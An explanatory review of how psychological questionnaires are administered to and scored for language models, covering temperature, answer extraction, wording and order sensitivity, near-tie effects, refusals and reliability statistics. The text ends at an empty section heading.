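# Convergent validity and wording sensitivity in questionnaires given to language models

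## How a language model answers a questionnaire

A psychological questionnaire is a set of short questions or statements that a person answers on a fixed scale, and the answers are combined into a score for an attribute such as extraversion, sexism or life satisfaction. Since 2022, researchers have given these questionnaires to large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and treated the scores as descriptions of the models. The questions have no correct answers, so researchers need something other than an answer key to find out whether a model's score describes anything.

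Early studies mostly tested OpenAI's GPT-3. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, assembled a "Machine Personality Inventory" from public-domain questions on the Big Five, the standard division of personality into openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A few months later Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, gave the model the 60-item HEXACO personality questionnaire and a 21-item scale of human values, and found a personality profile close to that of human samples. Other teams tested GPT-3 for psychopathic tendencies and compared its personality across nine languages, according to the survey of early studies in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023). Studies have since grown much larger. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues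 (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, analysed the answers of 50 models to 45 questionnaires.

The scores matter because people use them, or would like to. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) mentions safety assessment, where a questionnaire on risk-taking looks like an easy way to gauge a model's propensity for harmful choices. Developers also train their models towards a particular character, and a personality score seems to offer a way to check the result and compare models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) warns that a misleadingly low sexism score could lead people to deploy a model that still treats women unfairly.

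The stakes are higher still for well-being questionnaires, because someone may cite the score as evidence of how a model fares. Most researchers in the field make weaker claims. In their review, *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use words like "personality" only as names for patterns in a model's output, and leave open whether anything underlies those patterns.

### From probabilities to an answer

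A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. In the notation of Ye and colleagues:

P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = f(x₍<ₜ₎; θ)

Here xₜ is the next token and x₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it, including the user's prompt and what the model has already written. The symbol θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Model size means the number of parameters, usually given in billions (B). The open models that Jung and colleagues tested range from 1B to 123B, but companies often keep the size of their commercial models secret.

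In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of books, articles and websites. This produces a base model, which continues whatever document it gets. Given a questionnaire item, it might continue with a number, the next item, or a paragraph about the history of the test. Post-training then adjusts the model's parameters, using a smaller set of human-annotated examples or people's judgements of its outputs, until it follows instructions and replies as an assistant. Most questionnaire studies use post-trained models because those are the ones the public talks to. Post-training can also change the answers, since developers use it to instil some attitudes and to make the model decline some topics.

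Suppose the item is "I see myself as someone who is outgoing, sociable", with options from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and suppose the model puts probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.20 on the five options. The average answer is then

1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.20 = 3.6.

The answer a researcher sees depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software samples from these probabilities. For a temperature T above zero, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Temperatures below 1 make the most probable token even more likely, while temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more equal. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

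| Temperature | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 3.82 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 3.60 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 3.36 |

At temperature zero the model answers 4 every time, so its answers don't show the 60% of probability on the other options. The most probable answer is 4, and the average of the distribution is 3.6. Both numbers are correct, but a paper that reports only "the model's score" could be reporting either.

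Studies differ in the temperature they use and how many times they repeat each question. Meyer and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero to remove sampling noise. Jung and colleagues kept each model's default temperature and repeated the questionnaire five times with different random seeds. Miotto and colleagues tried eleven temperatures from 0 to 1 and collected 100 answers per item at each temperature above zero. More repeats make the average more precise; with the probabilities above, at temperature 1, its standard error is about 0.48 points for five answers and about 0.11 for a hundred. Temperature can also change the result, as when GPT-3 gave its age as 33 at temperature zero and as 25.6 on average at temperature 1.

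Real distributions may be more lopsided than the invented one. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), most models put a probability close to 0 or 1 on "yes", so the peak and the average nearly coincide and temperature has little effect. But those items were common-sense statements, and a model may well spread its probability more widely over a five-point scale of sociability.

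### Items, scales and keying

Jung and colleagues, for example, used the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, a sexism questionnaire with 22 items. Each item is a statement with six response options, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eleven items form a hostile sexism subscale ("Women are too easily offended") and the other eleven form a benevolent sexism subscale ("Women should be cherished and protected by men"). The score on each subscale is the average of its item scores.

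Sixteen of the items are forward-keyed, so agreement indicates more sexism. The other six are reverse-keyed, so agreeing that "Feminists are making entirely reasonable demands of men" indicates less. Before averaging, the researcher flips the answers to reverse-keyed items by subtracting each from the sum of the lowest and highest options. On this scale, an answer of 1 becomes 5 − 1 = 4. A respondent who answers 4 to the item about taking offence and 1 to the item about feminists therefore scores 4 on both. Test designers mix the two kinds partly to expose response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the item's content.

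The direction of the printed options varies too, and a missed flip turns a score upside down. On the values scale that Miotto and colleagues gave to GPT-3, 1 means "very much like me" and 6 "not like me at all", so they inverted every answer to make high scores mean that a value is important. Jiang and colleagues used lettered options from "(A). Very Accurate" to "(E). Very Inaccurate". For a forward-keyed item A earns 5 points and E earns 1; for a reverse-keyed item the points run the other way. Their score for a trait d is

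Score_d = (1/N_d) Σ f(answer to item α),

where the sum runs over the N_d items for that trait and f converts the letter into points according to the item's keying.

A score of this kind means little on its own, so psychologists compare it with the scores of a norm group, a large sample of people who took the same test. A later revision of the study by Jiang and colleagues reports an extraversion score of 4.00 for GPT-3.5, against an average of 3.41 across 619,150 sets of human responses. This makes the model look more outgoing than the average respondent, provided its answers and the human ones measure the same thing.

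### Getting the answer out

A language model answers a questionnaire by producing text rather than ticking a box, so researchers have to convert its reply into a number. The simplest way is to ask for the number and search the reply for it. Jung and colleagues did this with a short pattern-matching rule, which worked in at least 98% of the 100 replies they checked by hand for each model. Older models were less reliable at replying with a number. Miotto and colleagues discarded 1.73% of GPT-3's personality answers, mostly because the model had replied in prose, as in "I would not feel like panicking even in an emergency".

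In *QSTN*, a software package for running questionnaires on language models, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) sort the methods for getting answers into three families. The first reads the probabilities of the answer options directly. The second restricts the model's output to valid options. The third lets the model reply freely and then classifies the reply, often with a language model.

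Reading probabilities looks like the most informative method, since a single query recovers the whole distribution in the worked example, but it has practical problems. Some companies' interfaces return only the 20 most probable tokens. Others return no probabilities, so researchers must ask the same question many times and count the answers. The same answer may also begin with several different tokens ("yes", "Yes", or either with a space in front), whose probabilities researchers have to add up. And if the model tends to open with "My answer is" or "As an AI model", the first token contains no option.

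More seriously, a model's first-token probabilities can disagree with the answer it writes. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that on multiple-choice questions, these probabilities badly misrepresent what post-trained models go on to write. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had models predict the answers of real survey respondents and tested whether the predictions changed with the format. They presented the options as full text or with index letters, each in original or reversed order. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement across the four formats, models of 32B to 70B parameters scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 when they could write only a valid option. The task was to imitate other people, so the exact figures may not carry over to questions about the model itself.

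*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) nevertheless favours probabilities as less sensitive to the prompt than self-report. This conflicts less than it seems to with the poor results above, because the study scores whole candidate replies to realistic situations, while those results concern the first token of a multiple-choice answer. It is unclear whether scoring whole replies avoids the problem, and *My Answer is C* called for direct comparisons with written answers to settle the question.

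When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning becomes part of the text preceding the answer, so the probability of each option depends on which line of reasoning the model happened to produce.

### One item at a time, or all together

Because of this dependence on earlier text, it matters how the items are presented. Kreutner and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In single-item presentation, each item starts a new conversation, so the model has no access to its other answers. In sequential presentation, the items follow one another in a single conversation, as they do for a person filling in a form. In a battery, one prompt contains all the items and the model answers them in one reply. The battery is faster. On one 70B model, a large simulated survey took about an hour and a half as a battery and nearly nine and a half hours sequentially.

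Jung and colleagues gave the items in separate conversations to keep their order from influencing the answers. Miotto and colleagues tried two methods with GPT-3, and some of the scores changed greatly. They first gave it the values scale one item at a time. After the inversion, its average importance score was above 4.5 out of 6 for all ten values, including pairs that people seldom prize together, such as tradition and stimulation. When they included the earlier items and GPT-3's own answers in each prompt, the score for security fell from 5.87 to 2.69 and conformity from 4.51 to 2.17, while benevolence stayed above 5. They preferred the second profile because it looks more like a person's. But a system that continues a text in keeping with what came before would be expected to produce a more coherent profile anyway, so the coherence is weak evidence that the second set of scores is more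 accurate.

### Scores, constructs and error

Extraversion and sexism are constructs: attributes that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from a pattern of answers. The classical way to connect the answers with the attribute is a short equation:

observed score = true score + error.

A respondent's true score is the average result over endless repetitions of the same measurement, and the error is the difference between a single result and that average. In the worked example, if the repetitions are fresh samples at temperature 1, the true score on the item is 3.6, and a sampled answer of 5 has an error of +1.4. If the repetitions also vary the item's wording, the true score is an average over the wordings too and may differ from 3.6. The researcher has to decide which differences count as repetition, because the equation does not define this.

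Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated under conditions that should not matter. Validity is the degree to which the score reflects the construct the questionnaire is meant to measure. The word "true" in "true score" implies only reliability. For example, a model that answers 4 to every item has a perfectly stable score, whatever the items ask.

Psychologists usually assume that a human respondent is fairly stable, so they treat inconsistent answers as a fault of the questionnaire. Ye and colleagues point out that this assumption cannot be made about a language model, because the questionnaire may be flawed and the model itself may also shift with the context.

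## Why a rephrased question can get a different answer

A model is sensitive to wording if its answer changes when someone rephrases an item without changing its meaning. Suppose "I see myself as someone who is outgoing, sociable" becomes "I think of myself as a sociable, outgoing person", and the average answer falls from 3.6 to 3.1. Most people who use questionnaires assume that exact phrasing should not matter, so they would count the half-point difference as error.

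Other changes can move an answer just as far. An experiment that makes several of them together can't show which one was responsible.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording of the item | "I think of myself as a sociable, outgoing person" |
| Order of the questions | An item about shyness comes before this one instead of after it |
| Order or labels of the options | "Strongly agree" comes first instead of last, or letters replace the numbers |
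| Surrounding text | A plea not to refuse, or an unrelated task, accompanies the item |
| Random sampling | Nothing; the software draws a second answer at a temperature above zero |

The questionnaire software by Kreutner and colleagues has separate settings for question order, option order, option labels, synonyms and full paraphrases, so a researcher can vary one and hold the others fixed. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) took a similar approach in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*. They gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, which has tracked beliefs and values in many countries for about forty years. Some versions had typing errors, synonyms or a paraphrase in the question. Others reversed the options, removed "don't know", added or removed a middle option, or ended with "This is very important to my research!"

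Each model answered each version 25 times, which allowed the team to separate sampling from the other changes. The spread of the 25 answers to an unchanged question shows how random the model is. To measure the effect of a change, they compared the two sets of answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of answers that went to option x in the two versions. The divergence is zero only when the shares are identical, and the team counted an answer as fully robust only in that case. This standard is very strict, because a model that agrees with probability 0.525 under both wordings would give the same number of "agree" answers in two sets of 25 only about one time in nine. Some of the apparent fragility of the more random models is therefore sampling noise.

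Even the largest models were sensitive to paraphrasing. All nine models also chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. In a later version of the study, almost all of the 18 models did the same.

Many studies can't separate these effects because they collect too little data. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that some evaluations use the most probable answer or a single sample, and often omit the sampling details. With one sampled answer per wording, a researcher can't tell whether a different answer came from the new wording or from random sampling.

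### Paraphrase sets for the World Values Survey

Google did some of the earliest systematic work on paraphrases in 2022, using its language models LaMDA and PaLM, which it has since replaced. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) describes writing 6 to 20 paraphrases of each World Values Survey item. For example, "How important is family in your life?" became "How much does family matter in your life?" Johnson then averaged the probability of each answer option across the paraphrases.

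The probabilities sometimes shifted when "God" was written in lowercase, when "organisation" became "organization", or when the question contained a negation. Averaging noticeably changed the final scores. The survey places countries on an axis from traditional to secular values. On that axis, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored 0.29 with one wording per item and 0.59 with the paraphrase sets.

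Johnson also found an effect of the answer options that is easy to mistake for wording sensitivity. Whatever the question was about, the models gave more probability to "somewhat important" than to "moderately important", and very little to options containing "rather". Rephrasing the question wouldn't remove this effect. Even deleting an option that the model hardly ever chose could change the probabilities of the others. In Johnson's example, removing "not at all important" lowers "very important" from 84% to 75% and raises "not very important" from 7% to 15%. If the deleted option were irrelevant, the ratio between the other two would have stayed the same.

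### Question order and the QQ equality

In a September 1997 poll, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first, and half about Gore first. When Clinton came first, 50% said he was honest and trustworthy, compared with 57% when he came second. For Gore, the figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second.

One quantity hardly moved. The proportion of people who gave different answers to the two questions, trusting one man and not the other, was 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other. The QQ equality, short for "quantum question", is the prediction that these proportions are the same. For two yes-or-no questions A and B, define

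q = P(the answers differ, A first) − P(the answers differ, B first).

The equality holds when q = 0. Probability theory doesn't require this, since different people answer in each order, yet the equality held closely in 72 sets of human data. A theory that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement predicts it. In this theory, answering a question changes the respondent's state, so the order of the questions affects the answers, but only in ways that keep q at zero.

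Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, tested whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open language model, follows the same rule. The test used 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from historical surveys. Kang asked the first question and read the probabilities of its two answers. Kang then wrote each possible answer into the conversation, asked the second question after it, and read the probabilities again. Multiplying the probability of each first answer by the probability of each second answer that followed it gives the probability of every pair of answers. Kang repeated the procedure with the questions in the opposite order and calculated q, counting any value within 0.02 of zero as satisfying the equality.

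Five pairs satisfied the equality and thirteen violated it. But q can be near zero even when order changes the answers. On one pair, the model answered "yes" to both questions with probability 0.387 and "no" to both with probability 0.613. With the order reversed, it answered "no" to both almost every time. Its two answers matched in either order, so q was zero, even though the "yes" rate dropped by 39 points. The equality can also hold without any quantum mathematics, because a respondent who repeats the first answer with some fixed probability and otherwise answers afresh would satisfy it.

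The violations are hard to interpret too. In 17 of the 18 pairs, more than half of the probabilities that Kang read were above 0.99 for one answer, so there was hardly a distribution to analyse. Thirteen pairs used the labels A and B, and four of these switched between satisfying the equality and violating it when Kang swapped the labels. On one pair, q went from −0.56 to +0.92. The experiment shows that this model's answers depend on both order and labels, but it doesn't establish whether the model handles question order as people do.

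### Near-ties

A small effect of wording can reverse an answer if the model was close to undecided. Suppose an item has two options, "agree" and "disagree", and p is the probability of "agree". The log-odds of "agree" are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when the options are equally likely, positive when "agree" is more likely and negative when it is less likely.

If the log-odds of "agree" are +0.1 with the original wording, the probability of "agree" is 52.5%. A paraphrase that lowers the log-odds by 0.3, to −0.2, reduces that probability to 45%. At temperature zero, the model's answer changes from "agree" to "disagree", and a paper that records only the top answer would report a complete reversal, even though the probability moved by only 7.5 points. A researcher who sampled 100 answers per wording at temperature 1 might not notice the difference, because it is about the size of its standard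 error.

The same shift in log-odds has much less effect when the model already strongly favors one answer. If the log-odds of "agree" start at +3, lowering them by 0.3 reduces the probability of "agree" from 95.3% to 93.7%, and the answer at temperature zero stays the same.

There is good evidence that something like this happens in recent models. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 1.35 million trials. Huang asked the models whether they approved of a course of action and, in a separate conversation, whether they opposed it. A consistent respondent who says "yes" to one question should say "no" to the other.

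Huang also needed a measure of each model's leaning that didn't depend on yes-or-no answers. The models therefore rated each course of action and its alternative on numerical scales, under 24 combinations of scale, direction and wording. The difference between the average ratings is the stance θ, which runs from −1 to +1. Where a model had a clear stance, its "approve" and "oppose" answers matched. Where θ was near zero they split widely, and in a consistent direction. Huang described the pattern with a short formula:

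p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

The function σ turns log-odds into a probability. The number m is the effect of the question's form, added in one version and subtracted in the other, and s sets how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other as its stance changes. With m = 0.1 and s = 0.3, the two versions of a dilemma with θ = 0.05 give probabilities of 62% and 46%, on opposite sides of 50%. For a dilemma with θ = 0.9, the probabilities are 97% and 94%.

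A model can therefore look robust because the questions were easy for it. The yes-or-no wording hardly changed the answers of GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning turned off, even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis lay near its tie. This is convincing evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash also looked steady on average, but only three dilemmas lay near its tie, and the fit showed sizeable wording effects that the other dilemmas had hidden.

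Near-ties have therefore been shown to make answers change, at least for moral dilemmas and reversed questions. They plausibly also explain many of the changes after an ordinary paraphrase of a personality item, but Huang didn't test that.

### Words, labels and negation

When two answers are almost equally likely, a small change in their probabilities can switch which one the model gives, but this doesn't explain why rewording changes the probabilities. One possible reason is that different wordings appear in different contexts in the training text. "God" with a capital letter is common in religious writing, while "god" appears more often in mythology and in arguments against religion. Spelling also gives a clue to where a writer lives, and countries differ in how religious they are. A model could learn these associations while learning to predict text, and its answers could shift accordingly.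 Johnson's experiments established that these small edits change the probabilities, but the explanation based on training text is still conjecture.

There is much stronger evidence that models favour particular answer labels. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models questions from the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau. The order and labels of the options governed the answers, and models tended to choose whichever option was labelled A. Recent models have biases too. Huang compared the "approve" and "oppose" answers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off and found a discrepancy of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. A bias towards the word "no" accounted for 0.70 of it, and a bias towards the last option for the other 0.21. Turning reasoning on reduced the total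 by 0.70.

A constant pull towards "no" can't by itself explain why a paraphrase changes the answer, though, since "no" is available under both wordings. It can make "yes" and "no" almost equally likely, so that some other influence determines the answer. It can also cause a contradiction when the rephrasing reverses the question. If a model answers "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", its first answer counts against the action and its second counts in favour.

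A model that strongly favours one answer word would contradict itself when a question is negated, even if it processed the negation correctly. This complicates the common claim that models mishandle negation, because contradictory answers don't by themselves show that a model overlooked the "not" or the "un-". Older models did give such answers. When Johnson asked LaMDA how important family was in its life, it replied "super important". Asked how *unimportant* family was, it said that it was close to its siblings and father but not to its mother. Most other early models that were tested were also inconsistent when a statement was negated.

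Huang checked this by removing the answer words. The models wrote their decisions in their own words, and a second model classified the replies. The resulting stances correlated well with the numerical ratings, with a median of 0.87 across 21 model configurations. For these dilemmas, much of the contradiction came from the answer format. That doesn't rule out real errors with negation, particularly in small or old models or on items with two negatives.

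### Refusals and characters

Post-training makes models decline some topics, so a rephrased item may get a refusal or a stock reply instead of a number. For example, a model might respond to "How happy are you?" with a trained disclaimer about being an AI, but answer 5 to "Rate your current happiness from 1 to 7."

Experiments have shown that refusals depend on the topic and the instructions. Huang had to analyse two dilemmas about veterinary medicine separately because some companies' models refused to answer them. Rupprecht and colleagues found that models rarely returned a valid option unless the prompt told them that they must pick one. A paraphrase with the same meaning could plausibly also cause a model to refuse, but neither experiment isolated that effect.

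If a new wording makes a model decline some items, it can distort the score even when the model's remaining answers stay the same. For example, a model that answers 5, 5, 2 and 2 on a four-item scale has an average of 3.5. If a new wording makes it decline the last two items and the researcher drops the refusals, the average becomes 5.

The most speculative explanation is that a question's style hints at who is answering it. A language model has learned to continue text by many kinds of writer, so a stiffly worded clinical item might lead it to answer like a patient filling in a form, while a chatty version might lead it to answer like a friend.

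Explicit instructions to adopt a character have large effects. In Johnson's early trials, telling a model to adopt a persona shifted its answers and could exaggerate stereotypes. When Kang told Qwen3-4B to answer as a survey respondent in a particular year, q for one pair of questions fell from about −0.01 to −1.00, the lowest possible value. We don't yet know whether an ordinary paraphrase can change the character without such an instruction, but an experiment could settle this. If the character changed, answers to many items should shift together in a recognisable pattern, such as lower extraversion with higher conscientiousness. If the model was instead nearly tied between answers, the reversals should be scattered and limited to the items on which it was undecided.

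### From a changed answer to "no attitude"

Wording sensitivity often serves as evidence that a model has no attitude to measure, where an attitude is a lasting tendency to judge something favourably or unfavourably. The argument runs:

1. If a model had a stable attitude, its answer would survive rewording.
2. Its answer did not survive rewording.
3. Therefore it has no stable attitude.

The logic is valid, so the argument depends on whether the premises are true.

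People can hold a view and still answer differently when a question is reworded. In American survey experiments going back to the 1940s, respondents have been more willing to say that the government should "not allow" public speeches against democracy than that it should "forbid" them, although the two policies are the same. Some respondents may lean only slightly one way, and "forbid" may sound harsh enough to change their answer. This is a more natural reading than that they have no views on free speech, which few researchers conclude. Similarly, a model could have a stable leaning of +0.1 and still change its answer whenever a wording subtracts 0.3.

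People are also sensitive to changes in wording, though some changes affect them less than they affect models. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and models the same text classification tasks with varied instructions. Both reacted to a new set of answer labels, but typing errors and reversed labels affected people less than models.

One of the first systematic comparisons on opinion questions, from 2023, covered nine models. The models generally did not show the response effects known from human surveys, and they reacted to changes that make no significant difference to people. Rupprecht and colleagues extended that work to another survey and more kinds of change. They found that models tended to favour the last option. People do this too, but typically in spoken surveys, and those who read the options tend to favour the early ones.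 A model's sensitivity therefore only partly resembles people's, and large effects from typing errors are stronger evidence against a stable attitude than large effects from "forbid".

The first premise also assumes that the rewording kept the meaning, and exact paraphrases are rare. Forbidding something means acting against it, whereas not allowing it can sound like only withholding permission. "How unimportant is religion in your life?" suggests that the answer will be "fairly unimportant", and "god" without the capital need not mean the one God of Christianity or Islam. A respondent who answers two such wordings differently may be reading carefully. This objection does not apply to swapping "organisation" for "organization", which means exactly the same, or to adding a typing error, which leaves the intended meaning unchanged. Such edits make the fairest test, though they reveal little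 about how a model would handle the fuller rephrasing in an alternate form of a questionnaire.

The second premise depends on what counts as an answer surviving a rephrasing. At temperature zero, an answer survives if the top option stays the same. A shift of 7.5 points that changes the top option then looks like a complete reversal, while a shift from 95% to 60% goes undetected. With repeated sampling, an answer survives if the distribution stays roughly the same, and the researcher has to decide how much movement to tolerate. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) sets a sensible standard, asking only that changes which don't affect a question's meaning should not cause drastic differences in the answers. It concludes from a failure only that the measured values may be unreliable. This is much easier to defend than the claim that the model has no stable attitude, because the fault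 may lie in the question.

Johnson goes further and argues that a model has no fixed values before it is prompted, and that the prompt helps create the answer it seems to reveal. The results from LaMDA and PaLM are consistent with this view, but also with a model that has a stable leaning and whose answers shift with the wording. Averaging over 20 paraphrases doesn't show which explanation is right, because one can average answers that have nothing in common.

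A better test is whether differences between items persist when the wording changes. A model with no stable leanings would rank the dilemmas in a different order with each new wording. Huang found that the order largely persisted. The models scored between 0.79 and 0.97 on an index where 1 means that a single randomly chosen form of the rating question preserves the ranking perfectly. This counts against the argument that models lack stable leanings, though the models may have seen these well-known dilemmas in training, and a stable ranking doesn't show whether they believe anything.

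When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues randomised the order of the answer options in the American Community Survey, the language models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options. The survey asks about household circumstances, and a language model has no household. A model may have a stable leaning on one question and none on another, so unstable answers to some items don't show that its answers to other items are unstable.

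## Reliability: does the same model give the same score again?

Psychologists check a questionnaire's reliability by repeating the measurement while changing something that should not matter. They can give people the same form twice, give them a rephrased version, or compare the items within a single form. Researchers have applied all three checks to language models, where they don't measure quite the same things.

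| Check | With people | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | The same people fill in the same form some weeks later | The software draws new answers to an identical prompt |
| Alternate forms | The same people fill in a version with rephrased items | The model answers the rephrased items in new conversations |
| Internal consistency | People who score high on one item tend to score high on the others | The same, but the "people" may be different models, assigned characters or repeated runs |

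### Repeated runs

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the scores from two sittings of the same test. When people retake a personality test after a few weeks, their mood may be different and they have forgotten some of their earlier answers, and both affect the correlation. A model given an identical prompt again has the same parameters and no memory of the first attempt, so only the random sampling differs.

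*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), a study of models that simulate survey respondents, avoids the term "test-retest" for this reason. Its simulated respondents' scores had average correlations of 0.63 to 0.69 between two runs. People typically reach 0.65 to 0.85 on short Big Five questionnaires, but the similarity means little because the two ranges reflect different sources of error.

A software update is the closest equivalent to the passage of time for a language model. Kishore (2026) warns in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* that companies update their models without notice. So a researcher who repeats a test six months later under the same product name may be testing a different model.

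Recent models differ widely in how consistently they answer the same prompt. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict how 340 Americans had answered two survey questions about vaccines. They ran each prompt ten times at temperature 0.2 and measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

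| Model | Vaccines are safe | Confidence in federal oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.970 | 0.976 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.972 | 0.984 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.600 | 0.769 |

Some of GPT-5.4-mini's low agreement may come from the statistic itself. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between runs with the spread of the answers, so the same amount of random variation lowers it more when the answers are close together. GPT-5.4-mini's predictions had only about a quarter of the variance of the real answers.

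In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) instead asked eight models for their own positions, using 42 questions on topics such as human nature, truth and the purpose of life. Two runs of the same model selected different options 13% of the time on average, compared with 22% for two different models. The same-model rate was 5% for Claude Opus 5 and 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so a single run of DeepSeek is weak evidence of how it differs from the other models. These figures include any effect of option order, because the researchers shuffled the options for every question.

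A score can be much steadier than the answers it consists of, because random errors in single answers partly cancel in an average. The 50 models that Plisiecki and colleagues studied gave the same answer to an identical repeated item only 70.5% of the time. But 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires with the same answer scale, and each model's average over those items was very similar both times, with a correlation of 0.915 across models.

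People don't always give the same answer twice either. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that people answered duplicate personality items the same way about 73% of the time, while nine models simulating those people ranged from 54% to 99%. A model that never varies is therefore a poor imitation of a person, and a questionnaire can be useful even if its answers don't repeat perfectly.

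### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes nearly all of the variation between runs, but it doesn't show whether the answer depends on how the item is worded. Suppose a model is almost equally likely to answer "agree" or "disagree", and a paraphrase changes which answer is more likely. At temperature zero, 100 runs of the original item would all give "agree", while 100 runs of the paraphrase would all give "disagree".

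*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) also argues that when models grade other models' work, resampling a fixed prompt measures a property of the sampler and holds the phrasing constant. Repeating a prompt at temperature zero can also make a result look more precise than it is if the researcher counts a hundred copies of one answer as a hundred observations.

Even reruns at temperature zero may not be identical. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digits of the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that companies often process several users' prompts together, and that the size of the batch can change the order of the calculations. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) adds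 that these small differences can change the top answer when two options are almost tied. A rerun may therefore reveal a near-tie by accident, but it can't replace a test with different wordings.

### Alternate forms

An alternate form directly tests the effect of wording. With people, a researcher gives both forms to a large group and correlates the two sets of scores. A single model supplies only one pair of scores, which is not enough for a correlation. Researchers therefore either correlate the scores of several models, which shows whether the same models still score highest, or correlate one model's answers item by item, which shows whether it still agrees most with the same statements.

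In an early test of this kind, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2023) gave 12 models an anxiety questionnaire in alternate forms and with shuffled answer options. Reliability was acceptable for only six of the models, according to Jung and colleagues' study of tests for sexism, racism and morality.

### Internal consistency

Internal consistency is the degree to which the items of a scale vary together across respondents. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's:

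α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ²/σₜ²)

Here k is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to item i across respondents, and σₜ² is the variance of the respondents' total scores. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If the items rise and fall together, the variance of the total is greater than that sum, and alpha approaches 1.

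If four items each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a covariance of 0.4, their total has a variance of 4 + 12 × 0.4 = 8.8, because each of the six pairs counts twice. Alpha is then 4/3 × (1 − 4/8.8) = 0.73. With ten such items, the total has a variance of 46 and alpha rises to 0.87, even though the items are no more closely related. Long scales therefore tend to have high alphas.

Every variance in the formula for alpha is calculated across respondents, so researchers have to decide what counts as a respondent. A single model at temperature zero gives one set of answers with no variance, which leaves alpha undefined.

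One solution is to treat each model as a respondent. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) did this and found alphas from 0.930 for boldness to 0.974 for deference. These alphas mean that models that scored high on one item in a scale tended to score high on the others, but they don't show whether any one model would get the same score on an alternate form.

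Alpha can be misleading when repeated runs of one model are treated as respondents. If the model answers each item in a separate conversation, the random variation in one answer is independent of the variation in the others, so the covariances between items are close to zero. Alpha is then close to zero too, even if the model's average on every item is perfectly stable. If the model answers all the items in one conversation, its earlier answers can influence the later ones, and that alone may raise alpha.

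A third option is to assign the model a different character for each run. Alpha then applies to that set of characters, and a high value may only mean that a model told to be outgoing agrees with several statements about being outgoing. With any choice of respondents, answering habits unrelated to the construct can also raise alpha.

### Splitting the variance

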